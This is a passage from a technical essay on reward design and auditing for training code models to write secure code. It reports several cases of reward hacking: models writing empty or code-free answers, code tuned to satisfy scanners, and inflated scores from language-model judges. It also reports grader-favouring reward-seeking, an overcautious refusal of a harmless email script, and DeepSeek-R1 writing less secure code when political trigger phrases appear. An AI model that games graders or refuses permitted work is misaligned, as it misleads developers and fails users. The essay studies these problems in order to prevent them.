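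Real rewards often use the share of tests passed, which makes it harder to keep function strictly ahead of security. With equal weights for the two, a safe program that passes six of ten tests scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, while a vulnerable program that passes all ten scores 0.5. To prevent this, passing one more test must add more to the reward than the whole security score does. With ten tests and weights that sum to 1, the security weight must be below 1/11.

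Even such a small weight can produce as strong a training signal for security as a large one. If four programs all pass every test and two of them earn a security bonus of 0.01, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with a bonus of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even tiny differences in reward, including accidental ones, such as those caused by a scanner's style warning.

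### When every program has the same flaw

If the model writes version A four times, all four rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model gets no indication that a check was missing.

This can easily happen with flaws that models rarely avoid. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one attempt in 144 avoided information exposure. If each program had that chance of being safe, only about 5% of groups of eight would contain at least one safe program (1 − (143/144)⁸). The real figure is probably lower, since some tasks are likely to be much easier than others.

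*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the wasted effort by adjusting how many tasks it draws. If it needs 100 tasks whose answers earn unequal rewards and only half of the previous batch qualified, it draws 200. This helps when safe programs are uncommon, but not when the model never writes one. PurpCode therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning on answers that reason through the relevant security rules. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without that stage was ineffective because the original model couldn't produce such reasoning.

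Developers could also add a security reminder to the prompt for part of each group, then train the model as if it had seen only the ordinary request. This borrows SecPI's idea of removing the security prompt before training, and could supply safe programs when a reminder is enough to produce them.

### Rewards from scanners

The simplest automatic measure of security is a static scanner. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a system called REAL with the reward

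reward = α × (1 if the scanner finds no flaw, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of tests passed).

REAL averages the two scores, so α is one half, and gives −1 to a program that doesn't run. The scanner looks for paths by which untrusted input can reach a risky operation, such as a database query. REAL's training algorithm is older than GRPO and compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group mean, but the formula ranks programs the same way.

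Yao and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards on SafeSQL, a set of database tasks.

| Reward | Passed the tests | Scanner found no flaw | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Scanner only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Both | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on tests alone taught the model to write queries open to SQL injection almost every time, and two smaller models changed in the same way. The tests never rewarded injection, so putting the user's text directly into the query was probably just an easier way to get the right answer. The effect was much smaller on a broader set of security tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter model's scanner pass rate fell from 39% to 35%. Still, the results are strong evidence that a reward that doesn't measure security can make a model's choices worse.

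The 100% in the table is weaker evidence because the same scanner produced the reward and graded the final test. A model that had only learned to pass this scanner's checks would score just as well.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives function a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4. It also divides the function score into stages, so that failed programs don't all score the same and a weak model has something to learn from. A program gets 0.2 if its code is valid, 0.4 if it also runs, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

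However, their evaluation provides no evidence about security. It used only 20 prompts for each of four models, and the scanner found no faults, so the security score never varied. Three of the models averaged a total reward of 0.40, which a program receives if it achieves nothing and the scanner finds no fault in it. Only one of the 80 programs passed any test.

PurpCode uses tests for ordinary programming tasks but only a scanner for security tasks. During development, the model learned to give answers with no code, which always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues then reserved the full reward of 1 for answers that contain code and pass the scanner. A refusal gets 0.8, since some requests are malicious and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

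That reward for refusing is generous, giving the refusal an advantage of about 0.8 in a group with one safe program, one refusal and two vulnerable programs. Even so, the trained model didn't refuse too often. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the share of 589 harmless coding requests answered with code that passed the scanner rose from 84% to 97%. A refusal in one published example is more questionable. The user asked for a script that sends an email and said not to consider security measures. If only the user bears the risk, a warning would respect the user's choice better.

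PurpCode's larger problem is that it doesn't require the code in security tasks to work. During reinforcement learning, the same 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test graded by a scanner rose from 55% to 98%. But on the Python tasks in Peng and colleagues' CWEVAL benchmark, which tests both function and security, the rate of correct and secure code stayed at 52%.

### Rewards for individual tokens

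GRPO normally applies one advantage to a whole program, so the line with the ownership check gets no more credit than the import lines. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, try to direct the credit more precisely. In their system, SRCode, a large teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a protection. Each token *t* in a program of *n* tokens then receives

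reward(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + 0.2 if *t* belongs to a protection + *G* / *n* if the program is vulnerable.

Here *r*(*t*) comes from an ordinary reward model, and *G* is a negative number that depends on how many flaws the teacher finds and how serious they are. SRCode spreads this penalty across the whole program because a missing check has no tokens to penalise.

On CWEVAL's C and C++ tasks, training with token rewards raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that were both correct and secure from 28.9% to 38.5%. The same training without token rewards raised it to only 30.8%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the token rewards account for about four tasks. That is encouraging but could partly be due to chance.

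In one task, a function had to read a list position from text and return −1 if the position was invalid. When the model was trained without token rewards, its code checked the position but shut down the whole program if the check failed, so anyone who sent a bad value could stop the service. When it was trained with token rewards, its code returned −1.

The formula may have a weakness, because each extra protective token adds 0.2 to the reward. Quan and colleagues limit the penalty for vulnerabilities to 0.2. If that limit applies to the whole program, as the formula suggests, two protective tokens add more to the reward than the worst vulnerability subtracts. A model could then raise its score by adding checks that stop no attack, provided the teacher marked them as protections.

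### SecCoderX and its reward model

SecCoderX, the system in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaces the scanner with a reward model trained to recognise vulnerable code. It draws on large public collections of vulnerable programs and their fixes, which researchers built for detecting flaws. These collections contain code but not the requests that led to it, so SecCoderX first creates the requests:

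1. A language model reads a vulnerable function and suggests five or ten projects that might need similar code. One C function that set a server's default folder mishandled links in the file system. The suggestions included a program that runs automated builds and a music program that loads plug-ins.
2. For each project, the language model writes a programming task that is likely to produce the original kind of flaw. Its instructions forbid it to ask for unsafe code or hint at the flaw.

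This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 kinds of flaw in five languages. Some of the tasks specify more than an ordinary request would. For example, the task for the build program explicitly requires a user's path to stay inside the workspace, so it leaves open only how to enforce that.

The reward model has 8 billion parameters. It first learned from 37,000 examples to describe what a program does, list the flaws it might have and check each one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts. SecCoderX also gives it the kind of flaw each task is likely to produce, which makes judging the program easier.

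It still makes many mistakes. Its average recall on four benchmarks was 81.2%, so it misses nearly one in five vulnerable programs. Its precision was 59.4%, so about four in ten of the programs it flags are safe. With equal numbers of safe and vulnerable programs, these figures imply that it would flag 81% of the vulnerable ones and 56% of the safe ones. Its verdicts are therefore informative, but a safe program would be more likely to lose the security reward than to get it.

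A reward model can also reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. In one published example, the model correctly labels a function as vulnerable, but its explanation is that the code writes to memory before checking a batch number, when the code shown does the check first. Training on verdicts alone doesn't penalise such an explanation.

SecCoderX doesn't run functional tests during training, because writing them for 24,000 tasks would be expensive. It compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training, on the assumption that a similar program probably still works. The full reward is

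reward = *F* + *V* + *N* + *V* × *N* × (1 + *T*),

where:

- *F* is 1 if the answer has the right format.
- *V* is 2 if the reward model judges the program safe, and 0 otherwise.
- *N* is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if its length changes more than that.
- *T*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original's syntax tree that the new program preserves. A syntax tree represents a program's structure, such as which statements are inside which loop, and this comparison ignores the names of variables.

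| Program in the right format | Reward |
|---|---|
| Judged safe, similar length, 90% of the structure preserved | 7.8 |
| Judged safe, similar length, 30% of the structure preserved | 6.6 |
| Judged vulnerable, similar length | 2 |
| Judged vulnerable, more than 50% longer | −1 |
| Judged safe, more than 50% longer, 90% of the structure preserved | −6.6 |

The last term is meant to reward security only when the program stays usable, and it does reject empty functions. But *N* is negative for a program of unusual length, which makes the product negative. If the length has changed so much that *N* is −2, the program scores lower when the reward model classifies it as safe than when it classifies it as vulnerable. Whenever *N* is negative, a program classified as safe also scores lower the more of the original's structure it preserves. The designers could avoid both problems by withholding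 the security reward from programs of unusual length instead of multiplying it by a negative number.

SecCoderX measures its results by setting each vulnerable program's function score to 0, then averaging the scores of all programs. Unlike the correct-and-secure rate, this gives partial credit to safe programs that pass only some tests.

| Model | CyberSecEval | CWEVAL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
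| CodeLlama 7B | 21.0 → 25.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 20.0 → 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26.5 → 29.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 28.4 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.0 → 37.3 | 32.9 → 34.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 |

The paper's headline gain of about 10% is relative. For the largest model it is 3.4 percentage points, and most of that comes from CyberSecEval, where a language model judged whether the code worked. The gain on CWEVAL, which runs the programs, was only 1.4 points, though SafeCoder and ProSec both lowered this measure.

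### Similarity and safer architectures

Rewarding similarity to the original program may discourage safer designs that need a different structure. This is an inference from the formula, since SecCoderX's evaluation measured flaws and functionality but not architecture.

Suppose the original is a 20-line download service that builds paths from file names. Adding a path check takes two or three lines and leaves the rest intact, so the patched program scores nearly the maximum. Switching to random identifiers requires a table of records and changes to both uploading and downloading. If that brings the service to 35 lines, it is 75% longer and scores −3 at best, which is lower than the original vulnerable program's score.

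The formula also penalises moving protection into a library. Replacing the service's own file handling with a call to a shared function such as `open_upload` might shrink the service from 20 lines to eight. This 60% reduction would get the same penalty as an empty function.

The syntax-tree term does less harm than the length term. A safe program of similar length scores at least 6 even if it preserves none of the original structure, which is well above the score of a vulnerable one. But a small patch scores higher, so repeated training would favour the patch.

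SecCoderX's experiments give this concern some support. Without the syntax-tree term, the share of safe programs rose by 2.0 points and the function score fell by 5.6. The combined measure rose by 0.5, which is too little to justify dropping the term but does suggest that the term also blocks some good fixes. Functional tests would be a better safeguard because they allow any design that works.

### Raising the score without improving the program

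Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Empty functions are the simplest case. PurpCode's model stopped writing code, and in early experiments with REAL, a model trained only on the scanner's results produced programs that were empty or contained only comments. Requiring the functional tests to pass stops this, as long as the tests are good enough.

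Code written to suit a scanner is harder to notice. In one example that the SecCoderX paper presents as a security improvement, the task was to add a slash to the end of a text in C. The original program reserved exactly enough memory and then used `strcpy` and `strcat`, two standard functions that copy text without checking how much space is available. The trained model also reserved exactly enough memory but used `strncpy`, which limits how much it copies. The paper says the original would overflow if the text grew between measuring and copying. That could happen only if another part of the program changed the text at that moment, so in ordinary use both versions are equally safe. Using `strncpy` is probably a better habit, but a scanner that flags every `strcpy` would record a larger improvement than users get.

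A reward can encourage needless checks if it gives credit for protections and doesn't account for their drawbacks. Functional tests can expose some of these checks. For example, an upload service might reject every file name that contains two dots in a row, which blocks some path traversal attacks but also blocks a harmless file called `notes..txt`. A test that uploads this file would fail. Five redundant checks for a missing record would pass every functional test, so discouraging them requires a human review or a small penalty for unnecessary code.

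The functional tests can be too loose. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models searched for changes that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found such changes for 22.4% of 49 real software tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. The figures show that a stronger model can find more gaps in the same tests. They don't measure how many wrong programs get through, because some of the differences may be legitimate choices the specification leaves open.

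A language model judge is not a reliable replacement for tests either. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini repair its own programs over five rounds, using feedback from a second copy of the model that judged the code by reading it. The judge's approval rate rose by 16 percentage points, but the correct-and-secure rate on hidden tests didn't change. The experiment involved no training, so repeated attempts to satisfy a weak judge are enough to inflate its scores.

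Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to seek the grader's approval more generally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions chose the grader's favored behavior more often. A coding model with this tendency might add a path check because it expects a scanner to look for one, and leave out an ownership check that the scanner can't assess.

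More varied training may not solve the problem. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, greater variety favours strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward is one of them. Looking for possible attacks is another, so variety could also help security. This is more likely if real attacks determine the reward, because the model must then remove the flaw to satisfy the grader.

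### Rewards from attacks on the running program

Le and colleagues' system, FALCON, bases its reward on attacks. Before training, a language model reads sample solutions to each task and writes a set of small attack scripts. The scripts supply hostile input, and a fixed rule determines whether the attack worked. For the download endpoint, a script might place a file containing a unique marker outside the upload folder, then request it with `../`. The rule records a successful attack if the endpoint returns the marker.

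The attack script could also cause the harm itself, for example by opening the secret file and printing the marker. FALCON checks each script before running it and discards any that replace the tested function or perform the forbidden operation themselves. After the run, it checks the record to confirm that the tested function caused the harm.

During training, a program loses its security reward only if it crashes in a dangerous way or one of 21 fixed rules detects a successful attack. If the evidence is unclear or no valid attack ran, the program counts as safe. Le and colleagues chose this because repeated false alarms would penalise correct code and push the model towards excessive checks. The drawback is that flaws the attack scripts don't reach are not penalised.

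The table compares this reward with REAL's scanner and SecCodePRM, a trained reward model. All the systems used GRPO, gave function and security equal weight, and trained on the same 655 tasks. The table shows how often each system's code was both correct and secure on 164 other tasks, according to functional and security tests not used in training.

| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
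|---|---|---|
| REAL's scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Scanner and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and scanner | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Attacks worked better as a reward than either the scanner or SecCodePRM, and adding a second measure to the attacks helped further. Combining the scanner with SecCodePRM did not help, perhaps because neither measures what the program does. In the smaller model, the scanner and SecCodePRM rewards kept rising during training while results on the separate tests got worse, as one would expect from reward hacking.

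Yao and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared their scanner with ready-made security tests. On the same benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 61.6% with the scanner's reward and 31.7% with the tests. But they also used the scanner to score the results, which favoured the model trained on it. Le and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because they scored every system with separate tests. FALCON may also have had better attacks than the ready-made tests, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

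FALCON adds its functional and security scores, so a program that fails every functional test but resists attack earns 0.5, the same as a working program that an attacker can exploit. Withholding the security reward until the program passes the functional tests would remove this tie. The attack scripts also stay the same throughout training, so a model might learn to block only those attacks. Writing new scripts as the model improves would make that harder but require more computation.

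### A reward for each kind of open choice

For a protection with almost no downside, such as the path check, a suitable reward is 0 if the program fails its functional tests, 1 if it passes them and 2 if it also resists the attacks. The functional tests should include unusual but legitimate inputs so that an overly strict check loses points. The attacks should depend on the request. If the owner wants to let any logged-in user open a file, a second user's download should not count as an attack.

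A protection with a real price, such as a short login session, needs a reward that includes the price. For working programs, developers could use

reward = −(expected loss from attacks + cost of the protection),

with a lower fixed score for every broken program. In the earlier example, daily logins saved $1,000 in expected losses and cost users almost $30,000 of their time, so this reward would favour the 30-day session. The training task has to describe the users, their devices and the sensitivity of the data, or the model can't know which answer will score well. When the request gives no such information, every session length within a reasonable range should earn the same reward. A separate point could go to a program that makes the limit easy to change and an answer that tells the user what it is.

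When each option guards against a different attack, the reward should use the expected losses only if the task describes how the program will be used. Locking accounts after failed logins would then score higher for the payroll service and lower for the auction site. Without that information, working programs with and without the lock should get exactly the same reward, because even a small difference can affect training. If the scanner has a rule against unlimited guessing but none against locks that trigger too easily, the program with the lock might score 0.01 higher. In a group where everything else is equal, GRPO would amplify that difference until it had the same effect as a large one, training the model to lock accounts everywhere, including on the auction site.

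## How to check that a trained default is real and holds

A developer who has trained a model with one of these rewards needs to check both whether a particular download endpoint is secure and whether the model writes secure download endpoints unless somebody asks for something else. The first check requires examining one program, while the second requires testing many programs from many situations. Neither claim implies the other, because a model with bad habits may write a secure endpoint by copying a good example, and a model with good habits will still occasionally write a vulnerable one. An audit of the model also has to judge every program it collects, so errors in the judging method affect its results.

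### How often scanners are wrong

Static scanners take little enough compute to run on every program, but they mostly detect flaws by matching code patterns, so they can miss the same flaw written another way. Peng and colleagues give the example of checking a web address before redirecting a visitor. The scanner CodeQL has a rule that flags a program if it only checks whether the host name contains `.example.com`, a check that `a.example.com.attack.com` would pass. The rule misses a program that stores the domain in a variable and then makes the same kind of check, although that program accepts the same address.

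The paper also includes a vulnerable program that it labels secure, so it wrongly presents the rule's warning as a false positive. The program checks that the last two parts of the host name end in `example.com`, a test that `attack-example.com` also passes. Experts mislabel programs too, so an audit should also attack its "secure" reference solutions.

Scanners have high measured error rates. In one Copilot study, people found flaws in 74% of programs and CodeQL found them in 18%, so CodeQL caught at most about a quarter of the vulnerable programs. Peng and colleagues reran a scanner on 1,916 CyberSecEval samples that it had previously flagged as vulnerable. It flagged only 562 of them (29%) again, because many were fragments that it couldn't process properly.

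Scanners also disagree with each other. In an example from *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a SVEN-trained model wrote a program that rebuilds a Python object from a login token, which lets an attacker run any code on the server. CodeQL reported no flaw because it lost track of the data at an error-handling block. Another scanner, Bandit, flagged the program, and so did GPT-4o.

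These errors would matter less if they stayed the same before and after training. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are vulnerable, and a scanner catches half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% of all programs. If training halves the vulnerable share, the scanner flags 18%. If training instead leaves the vulnerable share at 40% but teaches the model to write flaws in forms that the scanner catches only 20% of the time, the scanner flags 14%, so the training that didn't reduce vulnerabilities looks more effective.

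Language models may be better reviewers. Anthropic had its model Mythos Preview search open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and outside security firms assessed most of a sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed, which matters just as much for an audit.

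### What an exploit test proves

If a test exploit gets a file from outside the upload folder, the program has a flaw, however safe its code looks. But if the exploit fails, we learn only that this one attack didn't work. For example, a filter that deletes every `../` in one pass stops a request for `../../etc/passwd`, so an audit using only that request would count the program as secure, although an attacker could still get past the filter with `.../...//`.

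Good exploit tests check more than a program's output. Peng and colleagues also check how long the program runs, whether it reads memory it shouldn't, and whether it has altered stored data. Running the tests on each task's insecure solution confirms that they catch one known mistake. A developer could estimate how many other mistakes they catch by weakening secure programs one protection at a time. If the tests detect 40 of 50 weakened versions, they miss about 20% of such mistakes.

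The test also has to recognise the harm. A crash is easy to detect, but sending one user's file to another looks like any other download. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes this problem for logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. For the ownership check, though, somebody still has to decide who may open which file before a test can detect a violation.

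### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input. The developer writes a specification in mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms, step by step, that the code meets it. Formal proof used to take so much expert work that few projects attempted it.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, which is called vericoding. In one task, the model must write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, and prove that the result always equals their sum. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and models usually had five attempts at each task. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. These rates aren't directly comparable,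 because most of the Lean tasks came from a collection that the other two languages lacked. In 2025, success on a related set of Dafny proofs rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so the specification has to be right too. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, some because they were badly translated between languages and others because their writers had left something out. "Every file the endpoint returns belongs to the person asking" has this problem, since an endpoint that never returns a file satisfies it. The team also had to block programs that got past the checker without a real proof, for example by using Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

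By October 2026, models could write proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic process turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB could make the test programs fail. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

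These proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and they assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they prove that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That is a strong guarantee against memory errors, but version A of the download endpoint could satisfy it too, because it exits normally even when it sends an attacker the machine's list of accounts.

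The proofs apply to machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But they don't carry over to the same library compiled for x86, the type of chip in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of a 64-bit x86 program under Linux, which its developers believe is the first such proof to be published. The program is statically linked, so it contains its own copy of the standard C library glibc.

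Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the checker verifies each step. People still need to read the specification and the model of the machine, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that these are now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise. Their argument is still sound, because a model that writes the program, the specification and the proof can leave the same protection out of all three.

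### A correct program that leaks a secret

Even a careful specification can fail to protect a secret if it leaves the wrong choice open. Suppose the file service identifies files by name. If a requested file doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, the specification requires an error but allows either "not found" or "forbidden". Here are two ways to write that requirement.

```python
return NOT_FOUND                                     # Version E
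return FORBIDDEN if file_exists(ref) else NOT_FOUND  # Version F
```

Both versions satisfy the specification, and a proof checker would accept either. But with version F, an employee can request `layoffs-march.pdf` and learn from the word "forbidden" that the file exists.

Security theorists call this the refinement problem. Refining a specification means settling some of the choices it leaves open, which a coding model does whenever it writes a program. The table lists the errors that someone without access could receive.

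| | File exists | File does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Not found" or "forbidden" | "Not found" or "forbidden" |
| Version E | "Not found" | "Not found" |
| Version F | "Forbidden" | "Not found" |

The specification permits the same errors in both columns, so someone who knows only the specification can't infer the secret from an error. Version F returns only permitted errors, but which one it returns depends on the secret.

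Jeremy Jacob drew attention to this problem in the late 1980s. In the 1990s, John McLean explained why ordinary methods miss it. Most requirements apply to one run of a program at a time, so if every permitted run is acceptable, a program that produces only some of those runs is acceptable too. But secrecy depends on how runs compare with each other, so removing some runs can destroy it. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later called requirements on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties".

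The remedy is to require that the user receive the same response in any two runs that differ only in files the user may not open. Version E meets this requirement and version F does not. Once a version meets it, settling further choices can't cause a violation, because every pair of runs that remains was already acceptable.

An exploit test can follow the same idea by requesting one file that exists and one that doesn't, then comparing the responses. It should also compare their timing. If version E takes 9 milliseconds when the file exists and 2 when it doesn't, the secret still leaks, and a proof about the response text wouldn't rule that out.

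### An audit of the model's habit

To test the trained default, a developer needs requests that call for a protection without mentioning it. Peng and colleagues' tasks avoid security words but make clear when a value comes from a user. The programs are also simple enough that a model should normally get them to work, so if more of them fail after security training, the training is a likely cause.

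Each task should come in several matched versions so that the audit can detect a default that is too strong or too weak.

| Request | What a good default produces |
|---|---|
| Return an uploaded file to its owner | Path check and ownership check |
| The same, with a reminder to write secure code | The same two checks |
| Return an uploaded file to any logged-in user | Path check only |
| Rename the photos in my folder once, then delete the script | Neither check |

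If the reminder still substantially improves the results, the default is incomplete. If the photo script comes back with access controls, the model has learned to add checks everywhere. The developer should also run every request on the pre-training version of the model to tell whether the training made the difference.

Training data should exclude whole categories of flaw so that evaluators can test whether the default transfers to them, as SecPI did between injection flaws and memory errors. The test tasks should be new. Tessa and colleagues warn that public benchmarks draw on websites that models may have read in pretraining, so a good score can come from memorization. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to satisfy its grader's criteria, so some tasks should look like ordinary work, with no scanner settings or test files in the repository.

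An evaluation has to score each program on both function and security. Tessa and colleagues cite one in which 71.91% of the programs from a SVEN-trained model counted as secure, but only 29.14% both worked and were secure.

### How many programs to collect

Suppose a model writes 300 programs for an audit and none is vulnerable. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. With a rate of exactly 1% and independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is

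0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

which is unlikely but not impossible. More generally, the highest rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence after *n* trials without a failure satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, that gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

| Independent programs, none vulnerable | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If a model writes a million download endpoints, even a 1% failure rate means 10,000 of them are vulnerable.

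This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated samples from one task are not. A model that misses the risk in a request will probably miss it again on the next sample. Suppose it always fails on 5% of tasks and never on the rest. An audit with 300 different tasks would almost certainly include a failure. An audit with 10 tasks and 30 samples of each also produces 300 programs, but there is a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance that it includes none of the tasks the model fails.

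Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. With *m* samples per task and a correlation *ρ* between samples from the same task, *n* programs are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With 30 samples per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 programs are worth about 19, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 14% instead of 1%.

For a fixed budget, more tasks are therefore usually better than more samples per task. A few samples per task are still useful because they distinguish a model that always fails on one task in twenty from a model that fails one time in twenty on every task. Both models have the same average failure rate, but the first lacks particular knowledge, while the second has the knowledge but applies it unreliably. Five samples per task would usually be enough to tell them apart.

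### Several turns of editing

Most tests give a model one complete request, but people often build software through a conversation. For the MT-Sec benchmark, presented in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned 792 single requests into 2,376 three-turn conversations. Each conversation ends with the same goal as the original request, so the same functional and security tests apply. The user adds features turn by turn in some conversations (expansion), changes earlier instructions in others (editing), and asks for a cleaner structure in the rest (refactoring).

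The table shows the correct-and-secure rate for some of the 32 models they tested. Aider is a coding agent.

| Model | One request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 with Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 26.1% | 37.0% | 40.3% |

Most of the drop in the correct-and-secure rate comes from programs that stopped working. With Claude Opus 4, the share of programs that worked fell from 64.6% for single requests to 45.5% for expansions. Among working programs, the secure share fell from 80% to 68%. If it had stayed at 80%, the correct-and-secure rate would still have fallen to about 37%, which accounts for about 15 of the 21 points lost. The remaining loss is still a problem for users, because working programs were more likely to be vulnerable.

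The drop seems to come from the difficulty of changing existing code, since longer prompts don't explain it. When the first two turns were about unrelated tasks, o4-mini scored 58% on part of the benchmark, about the same as its 56.8% for single requests. It scored 51.8% when all three instructions of an expansion came in one message, but only 38.7% when they came in separate turns. The scoring may exaggerate the difficulty, because the team joined the code from all turns of an expansion before testing it, and a language such as Go rejects a program that defines the same function twice.

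On editing tasks, o4-mini's correct-and-secure rate fell from 48.1% to 37.7% when it returned only the changed lines, as many coding tools do, instead of the whole program. The share of programs that worked but were vulnerable rose from 14.5% to 19.2%.

Rawal and colleagues also gave models a description of the likely flaw and its remedy. In expansions, o4-mini improved from 30.6% to 35.5% when the description came in the last turn, but only to 32.3% when it came in every turn. When the description was repeated, some models rewrote protections that were already correct.

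These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study didn't test any security training. Testing a SecPI model on MT-Sec before and after its training would show whether a trained default lasts through a conversation better than an untrained habit does.

### Irrelevant words in the prompt

A default should not depend on who the customer is or where they live. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's code seemed to change with such details. The company gave the model 50 coding tasks and added phrases to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. With no added phrase, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities.

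CrowdStrike collected 30,250 answers from the model across 121 combinations of phrases. Each combination had only 250 answers, five for each of the 50 tasks, so the 8-point difference for Tibet amounts to about 20 answers. Among 121 combinations, a few could differ that much by chance even if the phrases had no effect. The significant increases included several subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, which is better evidence of an effect than the Tibet difference alone.

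A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and its verdicts matched a human's on 91% of 85 sampled answers. That is reasonably accurate, but politically sensitive words in the judge's input might affect its ratings, a problem that exploit tests would avoid.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The sign-up and administration pages worked, but the website never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page. Every repetition produced a website with severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no count for that comparison.

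CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have given these words negative associations that spread to programming. That would resemble the emergent misalignment in Betley's experiments, but nobody has tested the explanation on this model.

Ordinary rewording had a much smaller effect in one example from Tessa and colleagues. When they rewrote a prompt for a SafeCoder model as a student's question, the share of secure programs fell from 89.0% to 86.3%. Even this drop may not be due to wording alone, because the original prompt asked only for a command, while the new one asked for a "shell command", which is especially open to attack. An audit should therefore check that a reworded request still leaves the same choice open.

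### Deadlines and long jobs

Neither MT-Sec nor CrowdStrike's study tested the effect of a deadline. An audit could test this by adding a sentence such as "I'm showing this to a client in ten minutes" to half of its requests. The model should still include the checks, because it can write version B almost as fast as version A. If the user instead says "Skip the login, the demo only has fake files", the model should leave the login out, because the user has knowingly waived a protection and bears little risk.

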